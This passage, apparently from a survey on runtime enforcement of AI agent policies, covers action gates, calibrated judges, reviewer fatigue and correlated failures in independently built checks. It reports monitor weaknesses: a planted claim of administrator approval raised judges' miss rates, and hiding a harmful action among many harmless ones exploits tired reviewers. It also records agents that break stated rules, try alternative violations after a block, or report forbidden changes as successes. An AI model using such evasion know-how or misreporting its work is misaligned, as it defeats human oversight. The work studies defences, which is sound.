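A gate can enforce some rules perfectly and others only approximately, whether a person or a model wrote them. It has to decide on each of an agent's actions before the action takes effect, with no information about what the agent will do next. Computer scientists worked out the limits of such mechanisms long before there were AI agents. Ray extends their results to agents that take irreversible actions under rules that may depend on a fallible judge.

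### Violations that show at a finite point

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered a monitor that watches a program run and stops it just before it breaks a rule. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*. A rule is a safety property if every violation shows at some finite point, after which nothing the program does can make the run acceptable again. "Never pay out more than €2,000 a day" qualifies, because the violation is complete as soon as the total passes €2,000. (The term is technical. A rule can matter a great deal for safety without being a safety property.)

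In the proof, the monitor observes only the current run, so the rule has to judge each run on its own. The rule can't rely on a later action to correct an earlier one, because the program might stop first. If it rejects a run, it has to do so after finitely many steps. Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property.

A fixed rule can still depend on what happened earlier. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that many violations belong to a sequence of actions rather than to any single one. An agent that reads a customer database and then emails an outsider may be leaking data, even though each action is harmless on its own. One of Schneider's examples, a ban on sending messages after reading a file, would prevent this kind of leak, and a gate can enforce it by recording only whether the program has read a file yet.

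Most owners want a looser rule than that ban, namely that no confidential information gets out. Schneider explains that no monitor can enforce this looser rule exactly, because whether information has leaked depends partly on runs that never happened. For example, an assistant's message "let's meet on Tuesday" reveals something about a confidential file only if the assistant would have written something else had the file been different. Monitors therefore enforce a stricter rule that prevents leaks but also stops some harmless messages. Tether's false blocks after broad text searches are an example.

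### Ray's theorem

Ray requires a gate to stop every violation and never interfere with an agent that is following the policy. Without the second requirement, a gate could succeed by blocking everything.

The theorem says that a gate can enforce a policy in this sense exactly when three conditions hold:

1. The policy is a safety property.
2. The gate has enough memory, of the right kind, to recognise which histories are still acceptable.
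3. The gate has access to every fact that the policy depends on.

In symbols, let *P* be a policy that permits at least one course of action, and let Good(*P*) be the set of finite histories that have not yet broken it. Let 𝒯 stand for the tests that the rule language allows, such as comparing a total with a cap, and let Π be the list of yes-or-no facts that the gate can look up. RA[𝒯; Π] is the class of sets of histories that a *register automaton* can recognise using those tests and facts. This is a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states, a few stored values, and a counter for each recipient or other key. Then

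*P* is enforceable ⟺ *P* is a safety property and Good(*P*) ∈ RA[𝒯; Π].

One direction of the proof constructs the gate. If a register automaton can recognise the acceptable histories, the gate runs the automaton alongside the agent and refuses any action that would take the automaton into a forbidden state.

For the other direction, suppose that *P* is not a safety property. Then there is some unacceptable run whose every finite beginning is also the beginning of an acceptable run. A gate that never interferes with acceptable behaviour therefore has to allow each action in turn, and so allows the whole unacceptable run. This is still true if the gate can decide at random or replace an action with a different one.

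Some current systems are designed to stay within these limits. For example, *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that enforces only safety properties over the recorded steps of a run, so each decision requires just one query to an SMT solver.

### Three policies for the office assistant

Ray applies the theorem to versions of the assistant's three policies: a ban on emailing personal data to anyone not on an approved list, a daily payment cap for each recipient, and a ban on sending after revocation.

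The revocation policy is the simplest. The gate stores one bit, which changes when the user revokes access, and sends nothing afterwards. But the revocation has to reach the gate in a form it can process, such as a button press. If the user writes "I think we should pause this for now", someone or something has to interpret the message first.

The payment cap needs one counter for each combination of recipient and day. The date has to come from a clock that the agent can't influence, since an agent that supplied its own dates could start a new day whenever it liked. Suppose that the cap is €1,000 and the assistant proposes four transfers on the same day:

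| Proposed transfer | Already paid to this recipient | Total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| €600 to Acme | €0 | €600 | Allow |
| €300 to Acme | €600 | €900 | Allow |
| €200 to Acme | €900 | €1,100 | Block |
| €200 to Birch | €0 | €200 | Allow |

The gate has enforced the policy perfectly, yet €1,100 has left the account. If the owner wanted to limit dealings with any one supplier, and Birch is a separate business, nothing is wrong. If the owner wanted to limit the day's losses, the cap was the wrong rule, and a single counter for all recipients would have been better. If a fraudster controls both accounts, the rule has failed even to limit dealings with one party. To prevent that, the gate would have to look up who owns each account, which the theorem assumes it can do.

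The policy on personal data is also a safety property, and it needs no memory. It fails only the third condition. The gate can look up the recipient on the approved list, but it has to rely on a fallible judge to determine whether the email contains personal data.

### Rules that no gate can enforce exactly

Suppose the owner wants the assistant to eventually confirm every payment to the supplier. If the assistant pays an invoice and then does nothing for a week, it hasn't broken the rule, because it might send the confirmation tomorrow. No delay, however long, is enough to break the rule, so the rule is not a safety property.

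A gate has no good response when the assistant proposes the payment. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with an assistant that would have sent the confirmation. If it allows the payment and the confirmation never comes, it can't get the money back. Theorists have also studied monitors that can hold an action and release it later. Such a monitor could hold the payment until the assistant sent the confirmation. Ray's gates can't do this, and holding the payment might not help in practice anyway, because the assistant may need the bank's receipt to write the confirmation.

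The owner could settle for a related safety property, under which the assistant may do nothing after a payment except confirm it. This rule prevents the assistant from moving on to other work, but it can't make the assistant send the confirmation. Schneider describes a similar rule for a seller who has taken a customer's money.

Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, because the violation is complete when time runs out. But a gate still can't enforce it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the ticking of a clock. A monitor can enforce "no logins for three minutes after a failed attempt" by blocking logins, but it can't enforce "answer every request within three minutes" because it can't keep time from passing. Ray's theorem avoids this problem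 by assuming that the gate can block every action that counts.

Rules about meaning fail for a different reason. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that, for a language model that can produce any finite text, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. For some rules, no such algorithm exists. For example, no program can determine, for every possible script, whether it would ever delete a file. However, a monitor that can stop each deletion as the script runs can enforce a ban on deletions exactly, because it doesn't have to predict what the script will do. This supports checking an agent's actions as they happen rather than the code it writes.

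Personal data is hard to detect because nobody can write down, for every possible email, whether it should be forbidden. "The colleague who left in March after her diagnosis" identifies someone to readers in the same office and perhaps to nobody else. The problem is still decidable, because emails have a maximum length and there are only finitely many of them. Once someone had decided which ones were forbidden, a program that classified them all correctly would exist, at least in the mathematical sense.

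The theorem limits what anyone can guarantee, but it doesn't imply that judges are inaccurate. Amer and colleagues stress that it sets no minimum for a filter's average error, so a judge could be right about nearly all ordinary email.

An owner who wants a guarantee can replace the rule with a stricter one that code can check, such as a ban on emailing anyone who isn't on the approved list. This enforces the original policy because a blocked email can't leak personal data, but it also blocks every harmless email to a new customer who isn't on the list yet.

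### Rules that no program can check in advance

It may be impossible to find out beforehand what a set of rules will do, even when a gate can enforce them. One basic check is whether a rule can ever be broken, because a rule that can't be broken never blocks anything and is probably a mistake. Mondl and colleagues' automatic critic, for instance, looks for rules that have no effect.

Ray proves that no program can perform this check for every rule if the rule language is too expressive. Two counters are enough if rules can raise them, lower them and test whether they are zero. A machine with two such counters, known as a Minsky machine, can carry out any computation. Ray shows how to write rules that imitate one, executing one instruction at each step, with "the machine has halted" as the forbidden state. The rules can be broken only if the machine halts, and no program can determine that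 for every machine.

These rules are still easy to enforce, even though the advance check is impossible. The gate follows the imitation one step at a time and blocks the action that would complete it. Basin and colleagues show a similar limit on checking whether a policy is enforceable at all. A program can always decide this for policies that a machine with finitely many states can describe, but no single program can do so for every policy written in a context-free language, which can also express nested structures such as matching brackets.

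Ray also describes a restricted language in which the check always works. Its main restrictions are:

- Counters can only go up.
- A rule can compare a counter with a fixed number but not with another counter.
- A rule about one recipient can use only that recipient's counters.

Two simplifications then make the problem finite. With a cap of €1,000, a total that has passed the cap can never come back down, so the checker can treat all such totals as the same. If amounts are in whole euros, this leaves 1,002 cases: 0 to 1,000, and "more than 1,000". The checker can also follow a single recipient instead of an unlimited number, because recipients don't affect one another. If any recipient's cap can be exceeded, so can that one's. The memory the check needs grows only polynomially with the length of the rules, but its running time may grow exponentially.

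Many common limits fit this language, including caps per recipient, rate limits, a requirement to log in before opening files, and the ban on sending after revocation. A daily cap also fits, because each new day gets a new counter and nothing has to be reset. Rules that lower a counter don't fit, such as a cap on a total that refunds reduce. Neither do rules that compare two counters, such as a requirement that total refunds not exceed total sales. An owner can still enforce these rules, and may be able to analyse a particular one by hand, but Ray's guarantee that a program can always check a rule doesn't cover them.

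### The trade-off that a judge faces

Where a policy depends on a semantic predicate, the owner has to choose a threshold for the judge's score, which trades misses against false blocks. For any tolerated miss rate β, there is a lowest achievable rate of false blocks:

roc(β) = the smallest false-block rate of any rule that misses at most β of harmful actions.

Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. The best rule ranks actions by how much more probable the evidence would be if the action were harmful than if it were harmless. No other rule that uses the same information can do better, even one that combines several judges.

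For some simulations, Ray uses an artificial judge whose scores follow two bell curves, centred at 0 for harmless actions and 2.5 for harmful ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best available choices for this judge are:

| Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 43% |

Each further reduction in misses adds more false blocks than the last. An owner can instead set the rate of false blocks. In *ConformalGuard* (2026), this cut the false-block rate of a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4 from 4.0% to 0.8%, but the classifier caught a smaller share of the cases it should have flagged, down 6.3 percentage points.

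More information can improve the whole curve, but only if the judge uses it well. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of tool calls. The calls in each pair had the same action and wording, and differed only in whether the instruction came from the user, who had authority to give it, or from a tool's output, which had none. A model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in only 15 pairs and gave both versions the same score in the other 108. A model with half a billion never distinguished between the two versions.

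### A calibrated bound on misses

A judge's scores don't reveal how often it will miss something. To obtain a bound, Ray uses *conformal calibration*, which sets the threshold from a sample of known violations:

1. Collect *n* examples of harmful actions and have the judge score them.
2. Choose a target miss rate δ and calculate *k* = (*n* + 1) × δ, rounded down.
3. Block every action that scores at least as high as the *k*-th lowest score in the sample. If *k* is zero, block everything.

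If the next harmful action comes from the same source as the sample, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all *n* + 1 scores. The gate misses the action only if its score falls below the *k*-th lowest in the sample, which has probability at most *k*/(*n* + 1), and this is no more than δ. The argument works for any judge, because a bad judge only makes the gate block more harmless actions.

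Calibrating to a 5% target requires at least 19 known violations, and a 1% target requires at least 99. The simplest way to cover a whole task is to divide the target among its steps. Keeping the risk below 5% over 20 actions then requires a target of 0.25% for each action and at least 399 known violations. Calibrating on complete tasks avoids this division, but the owner then needs a sample of complete tasks that resemble future ones.

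Ray tested 23 judges on 132 items from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were the goals of planted instructions. Ray repeatedly split the items in half, set each judge's threshold on one half and measured its errors on the other. With a 5% target, every judge had to block everything, however good it was, because each half contained only 17 or 18 violations and the method needs at least 19.

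With a 10% target, *k* is 1, so the lowest-scoring violation in each half sets the threshold. Gemma-2-9B, which Ray uses as the reference judge, missed 1.0% of the harmful items but blocked 78.0% of the harmless ones (95% interval 66% to 90%). With a 20% target it missed 13.8%, but the true rate could have been as high as 26.4%, so the test doesn't confirm that it met the target.

The 78% is due as much to the test as to the judge. The sample was small, and the judges were given only a line of instructions, without the tool call or earlier events. A planted goal, such as paying a particular account, can look just like a user's request. Ray also tried a set of 60 labelled actions, most of which were easier to classify. With the same 10% target, a 7-billion-parameter model missed 6.4% of the harmful actions and blocked only 3% of the harmless ones, while a 3-billion-parameter model from the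 same family blocked 58% of the harmless ones. These figures are rough because the set is so small, but they show how much the share of harmless actions blocked at a given target varies with the judge and the task.

With more data, calibration can leave an agent largely free to work. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) calibrated a judge for agents that operate smartphones. On 1,075 held-out cases with a 5% target, the system carried out about 90% of actions without intervening, and harmful actions that it carried out made up 2.42% of all cases. The target limits harmful actions as a share of all actions, which is a weaker guarantee than Ray's limit on the share of harmful actions that get through. If only 4% of proposed actions were harmful, a system that approved everything would meet the 5% target.

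Both guarantees assume that future cases don't differ systematically from the sample. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) lists three common ways this assumption fails: someone picked the test cases by hand, an update changed the agent, or an attacker chose new cases after seeing the old ones. A new judge or a reworded prompt also changes the scores, so the owner has to calibrate again. Ray's reruns with live agents show that blocking one action can change what the agent tries next, which can also make future cases differ from the sample.

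Attackers are the most serious problem, because they look for cases that the sample doesn't represent. Ray proves that if an attacker can raise the miss rate at each step by up to η, the bound for a task of *H* steps weakens from δ to δ + *H*η. To see how large η might be, Ray added a short claim of prior administrator approval to the 35 harmful items. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, this raised the miss rates of 8 out of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B's miss rate rose from 22.9% to 80.0%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed slightly fewer items with the added claim, though the differences were within the margin of error. A cleverer phrase might raise miss rates further, so these results give only a minimum for η.

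## How many real requirements rules can enforce, and what enforcement costs

Ray's theorem describes which policies a gate can enforce exactly, but not how many of the requirements people set for agents are such policies. To find out, Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks that test agents' safety or security, worked out for three agents which requirements could be enforced in code, and measured how enforcement affected the agents' work.

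### Requirements that nobody states

Most of the benchmarks contained nothing definite to enforce. Forty-nine (61%) gave the agent no safety instructions, and another 19 (24%) set only a general goal, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without explaining what that meant. For example, AgentHarm tests whether an agent will refuse to forge a passport, but it never instructs the agent to put safety ahead of the user's request. Only seven benchmarks (9%) stated requirements precise enough to check against a record of the agent's actions. The other five were too unclear to classify.

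Unstated requirements can also contradict each other. Hong and colleagues tried to reconstruct the rules behind CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark for agents that manage customer records. In one task, the agent was supposed to refuse, for privacy reasons, to say whether a sales lead was qualified. In another, it was supposed to answer almost the same question. No single rule fits both tasks, and an AI judge could only guess which answer the designers wanted.

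Five benchmarks had checkable rules that covered an agent's whole job, and all five were for agents with a narrow job and a few tools. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had such rules. This suggests that full coverage is harder to achieve for general-purpose agents, but benchmarks reflect researchers' interests, and companies may write better rules.

### What code could enforce

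Hong and colleagues studied agents from three benchmarks: an airline's customer-service agent (τ²-Bench), a car's voice assistant (CAR-bench) and an assistant for medical records (MedAgentBench). The first two benchmarks came with written policies. MedAgentBench had none, so GPT-5.2 wrote 50 rules for it and an automated hazard analysis added 38 more. The researchers then excluded anything that wasn't a requirement on the agent's behaviour or that the available tools made impossible.

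| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| Car | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| All three | 126 | 93 | 74% |

They considered six kinds of rule:

| Kind of rule | Example for an airline agent |
|---|---|
| API validation | Before cancelling a ticket, check that it belongs to this customer |
| Schema constraint | Reject any output that is neither a well-formed tool call nor a message to the customer |
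| Temporal logic | Block every other tool until the customer has logged in |
| Information flow | Keep other passengers' details from reaching the agent |
| User confirmation | Have code, not the agent, ask the customer to confirm a cancellation |
| Response template | After a cancellation, show a fixed summary instead of one the agent writes |

Simple checks were enough for 95% of the 93 enforceable requirements. The other five needed temporal logic or information flow, which take more work to build. API validation alone covered 81% of the airline agent's enforceable requirements. Yet the benchmark's tools often omitted such checks. The airline agent could cancel a flight that had already flown, because the rule against this appeared only in its prompt.

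A requirement counts as "enforceable" here if someone could write a rule for it, even if nobody has. Hong and colleagues coded only 23 of the 34 enforceable medical requirements. The benchmark already enforced one, and the other ten needed medical knowledge that the researchers didn't have, such as the correct dosage units for each drug. The medical policy is weak evidence of what hospitals want, since a model wrote it. The researchers had asked the model for verifiable rules, which should have raised the share that code could enforce, but this policy still had the lowest share.

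### What resisted

Code could not enforce four kinds of requirement. Some governed how the agent speaks, such as a rule that the medical assistant remain neutral. Others prohibited it from inventing facts. A third group required the agent to follow a procedure, such as asking for a customer's details before discussing the trip. The rest depended on common sense. For example, the airline agent may not offer compensation "unless the user explicitly asks for it", and someone has to decide what counts as asking.

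A developer can sometimes replace such a requirement with one that code can check. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This is stricter than the original requirement, because a customer who writes "you owe me for the hotel" has asked but gets nothing, but it also lets the agent offer compensation in conversation without using the tools. To enforce the booking procedure, a developer could split the job between two agents, with one collecting the customer's details before the other discusses the trip. That guarantees the order, but the developer has to rebuild the system, and a customer who starts with "I need to be in Oslo on Friday" may have to repeat it.

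The share of requirements that are hard to enforce with rules depends on the agent's job. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) found that steps in a required order made up 4.7% of an airline policy and 3.6% of a retail one, but 54.0% of a policy for telecom support. A support agent may have to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to try and check the result without changing anything in the company's systems, so a gate that examines only changes would never run. Hong and colleagues might therefore have found a much lower figure than 74% if they had studied telecom support.

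Coding agents do a much broader job than any of these. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,361 policies in the instruction files of 64 popular coding projects. Only 17% were purely about meaning or style, such as "always explain your reasoning". The computer could in principle observe whether the agent complied with the rest. Of those, 26.4% were specific enough to become fixed rules as written, 64.2% referred to something in the project, such as "the full test suite", and 9.4% depended on the current task.

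By these figures, fixed rules could enforce about 22% of all the policies as written. If someone looked up the project details, such as the command that runs the tests, the share could rise to at most 75%. The gap exists mostly because looking up those details takes work, not because rules can't express the policies.

Leaving these policies as prose is risky. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) reports that coding agents' failures are concentrated in instructions they almost never follow. A developer who spot-checks a few other instructions could easily conclude that the agent follows all its instructions.

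### Task success with and without rules

To test the common objection that rules make an agent less useful, Hong and colleagues ran their three agents with and without the rules. They used GPT-4o and GPT-5 for the airline agent and GPT-5 for the other two. Every agent had the full policy in its prompt, whether or not code also enforced it.

| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without enforcement | Tasks completed, without enforcement | Tasks completed, with enforcement |
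|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

When simulated users tried to make the medical agent break its rules, it broke them in 62% of runs. The rate rose to 78% when the agent had only general-purpose web requests instead of a separate tool for each operation.

With enforcement, no run broke an enforceable rule, but this was guaranteed because the same code defined violations and blocked them. The violation rates without enforcement are informative, though they may be slightly too high, because some checks needed extra information, such as the customer's ID, and a run counted as a violation if the agent couldn't supply it.

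The gains in task success are statistically significant for the car and medical agents, but not for the airline agent. The medical agent's gain is also not significant when compared with the version that used general web requests, which completed 64% of tasks. The experiment is better evidence that these rules did no serious harm than that rules generally help. The gains may have occurred because a blocked agent receives an error message identifying the rule it broke, and can then try something permitted.

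### When a block helps

Blocking an action can raise task success when the tool would otherwise make a forbidden change without returning an error. Suppose an airline agent tries to cancel a ticket when the airline's policy forbids it. The tool checks only that the booking exists, so it cancels the ticket. The agent reports success, but the task has failed because the booking record is now wrong. *Reason Less, Verify More* reports that 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures on the airline benchmark were silent in this way.

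The researchers added four gates that checked the database before allowing a change. The model's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and a repeat with 750 runs produced almost the same gain. Consistency improved even more, with the share of tasks the model completed in all five attempts rising from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The researchers didn't repeat that test, though, and the true gain could be from almost nothing to about 21 percentage points.

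Nearly all of GPT-4o mini's gain came from one gate, which checked whether a booking could be cancelled. It blocked 161 calls, all correctly. In one task, the customer lies to get a forbidden cancellation. The gate relied on the booking record instead of what the customer said, so agents with the gates handled this task correctly in all 16 runs. Agents without them succeeded at most once in 16. However, the gate on baggage changes blocked 42 calls, 40 of them legitimate, so fixed rules need testing for false blocks just as judges do.

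The gates didn't help in the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already refused forbidden changes. The success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance, though a bug in one gate also blocked some corrected attempts. An agent may also fail to recover after a correct block. In one airline task, the agent kept triggering the same gate and failed all five times. The researchers wrote and tested the airline gates on the same set of tasks, so the gains might be smaller on new ones.

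Another set of code guards, ToolGuard, did worse when Kang and colleagues tested it on the airline benchmark with GPT-5.4. It raised the success rate from 86.5% to 96.9% on tasks where the agent should refuse a request, but lowered it from 43.3% to 21.2% on tasks where the agent should make a permitted change. Overall success fell from 64.0% to 57.5%. With a judge that read the whole conversation and told the agent what it had missed, overall success was 71.0%.

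This comparison included only 26 tasks that called for a permitted change, and Kang and colleagues were also testing a competing system of their own. ToolGuard did make the agent more consistent, raising the share of tasks it completed in all four attempts from 46% to 52%. Hong and colleagues saw no such loss on the airline tasks, so the loss from enforcement probably depends heavily on how well the rules are written.

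### A judge at the gate

A judge can also make an agent less useful. Anthropic's auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary tool calls at launch, but Ray shows how much worse a weak judge can do. Ray ran a small agent, based on a model with 7 billion parameters, on AgentDojo tasks with planted instructions. There were 949 runs with no gate and 949 with each of two judges:

| Gate | Successful attacks | Tool calls blocked | Tasks completed |
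|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 0% | 25.4% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, low threshold | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, higher threshold | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |

The 3-billion-parameter judge stopped most attacks, but largely by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The drawback is clearest in the 560 runs that involved office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate. The judge still blocked 85% of calls in those runs and cut task success from 26.4% to 16.3%. The other judge barely affected task success, but its reduction in attacks could be due to chance.

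These results are weak evidence of how well the best current judges perform, because the 3-billion-parameter model usually couldn't distinguish a user's instruction from one in a tool's output. The agent also completed only a quarter of its tasks even when nothing blocked it. The results do show that a large fall in attacks isn't enough reason to recommend a judge.

### What a blocked agent does next

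A block changes what the agent sees, so it can change what the agent tries next. If a gate stops the office assistant from emailing the payroll file to a stranger, the assistant might paste the salaries into the text of a message instead. The gate might miss this second attempt, which would not have happened without the block.

Ray looked for this effect by repeating 389 of the runs with and without each gate. The 3-billion-parameter judge prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but another five succeeded only when it was present. For the 7-billion-parameter judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the additional successes to the agent changing its approach after a block. Some may be random variation, because results also differed between two rounds of the same tasks without any gate, with 45 attacks succeeding in the first and 38 in the second.

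Recordings of unblocked runs can't show how an agent would respond to a block. Two agents could behave identically when nothing blocks them, and their judges could have identical error rates, but after a block one agent might give up while the other proposes a new violation. Their recorded runs would look the same, so only a live test could distinguish them. This limits what replayed runs can show, including those used to evaluate Tether.

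A gate can make better decisions if it takes earlier blocks into account. In Ray's two-step example, the agent makes a second proposal if the gate blocks its first. The second is harmful 60% of the time if the first looked suspicious, but only 2% of the time if the first looked ordinary. The judge gives the second proposal the same score in both cases, so the gate needs a record of the first to tell them apart.

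To keep the chance of harm at 5%, a gate with this memory has to block an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per task, compared with 0.86 for a gate that uses only the current score and the attempt number (first or second). Claude Code's rule of stopping after three consecutive denials relies on a crude version of this memory.

### The reviewer's attention

Escalation depends on attentive reviewers. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who gets tired. After ℓ reviews, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

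r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches everything up to that point, 60% of dangerous actions after 45 reviews, and only 20% after 65.

Turan applied this to 125 coding actions, most of them chosen to be hard to classify, with a gate that used rules for clear cases and an AI model for the rest. The table compares escalating every action with the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through:

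| Reviews before tiring (C) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at the best rate | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating fewer actions means that the gate itself lets some dangerous ones through, but the reviewer catches more of those that remain.

An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. If C is 25 and the gate escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. If the gate escalates only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer starts to tire.

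These are simulations, and the benefit of escalating less follows largely from the assumption that reviewers tire. Turan's simulated reviewer never recovers, which overstates the problem for someone who takes breaks. It also starts out perfect, which is far too optimistic, since Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands they saw even early in a session.

Evidence from real reviewers is similar but harder to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.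 But the agents' code may have improved, which would justify approving more of it.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Code review can miss a command that deleted data or read a password, because the finished code may contain no trace of it.

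Approval prompts often make careful review difficult. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompts didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

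Letting users write their own rules could reduce the number of prompts, but only if they are willing to decide in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, a second had an AI model decide for them, and a third first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

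The people who wrote rules had the worst protection. About 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead in their group, compared with 46% under the AI reviewer and 40% when people decided on every action. The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts, down from 18, and personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Yan can't isolate why this group did worse, because the three systems differed in several ways.

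## Why separately built checks fail on the same cases

Every check stops some harmless work, so a second check is worth adding only if it catches harm that the first one misses. Engineers faced this problem when software began to control aircraft, railways and nuclear reactors. One proposal, *N-version programming*, was to have several teams write the same program separately and run all the versions at once. If the versions disagree, the system follows the majority or switches to a safe state. Swedish State Railways, for example, ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red whenever their results differed.

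The Swedish system resembles an action gate where any check can block. Supporters of separately built versions assumed that teams who never spoke to each other would make unrelated mistakes, so the chance of the versions failing together would be the product of their separate failure rates. If so, even mediocre versions would be good enough in combination, and one proposal was to buy them by mail order from hobbyists.

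### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, statistically tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 versions on the same million random tests and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

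Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one California program failed on 936, including all of those 323. If the two programs had failed independently at these rates, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 0.3 per million tests.

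Many of the shared faults were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others.

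Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. Another possibility is that testing removes one-off mistakes and leaves the shared ones. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) gives some evidence for this from an experiment with reactor software. Errors from the specification, which all the teams shared, made up 12 of the 104 faults found overall but 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing. Something similar could happen at an action gate. If a developer tests a rule and a judge on the same list of known attacks and fixes whatever gets through, the remaining misses will mostly be attacks that nobody thought to list.

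Critics of the experiment doubted that students were a fair substitute for professionals. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some supporters of N-version programming of making inaccurate statements about Knight and Leveson's work. Bishop points out that the launch program combines many conditions with "or", so an error in one condition has no visible effect unless all the others are false. Unrelated errors in two programs therefore tend to surface on the same tests, which Bishop thinks may make the launch problem something of a worst case. However, a later NASA experiment used a program with little masking of this kind, and groups of three versions still failed only four times less often, on average, than a single version.

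### The same test with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models in total, and asked for the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those passed all of a million further tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

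That ratio understates how similar the programs were. One very faulty program failed on 10,469 tests, and chance overlaps with it account for about three quarters of the 115 predicted under independence. Among the 13 Pascal programs, two or more failed together on 419 tests, when fewer than three would be expected if failures were independent. Even programs in different languages often failed alike. Of the 146 such pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same tests.

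The most common cause was a mistake in geometry. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs computed the circle that passes through all three. This isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. (If the points lie almost in a line, it can be enormous.)

Combining the programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues had groups of three decide by majority, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million tests, and the worst result fell from 10,469 to 419. The human-written programs had shown a similar benefit. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that groups of three were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were less reliable than some of the better single programs.

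Both experiments used only one specification, and Ron and colleagues generated only one program for each combination of agent, model and language. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers 224 problems, 12 models and five languages. It has separate measures for how differently two programs are written and for whether they fail on the same inputs. The distinction matters when choosing checks for a gate, because a Pascal program and a Rust program can differ in every line and still contain the same mistake about circles.

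### Why separate development is not enough

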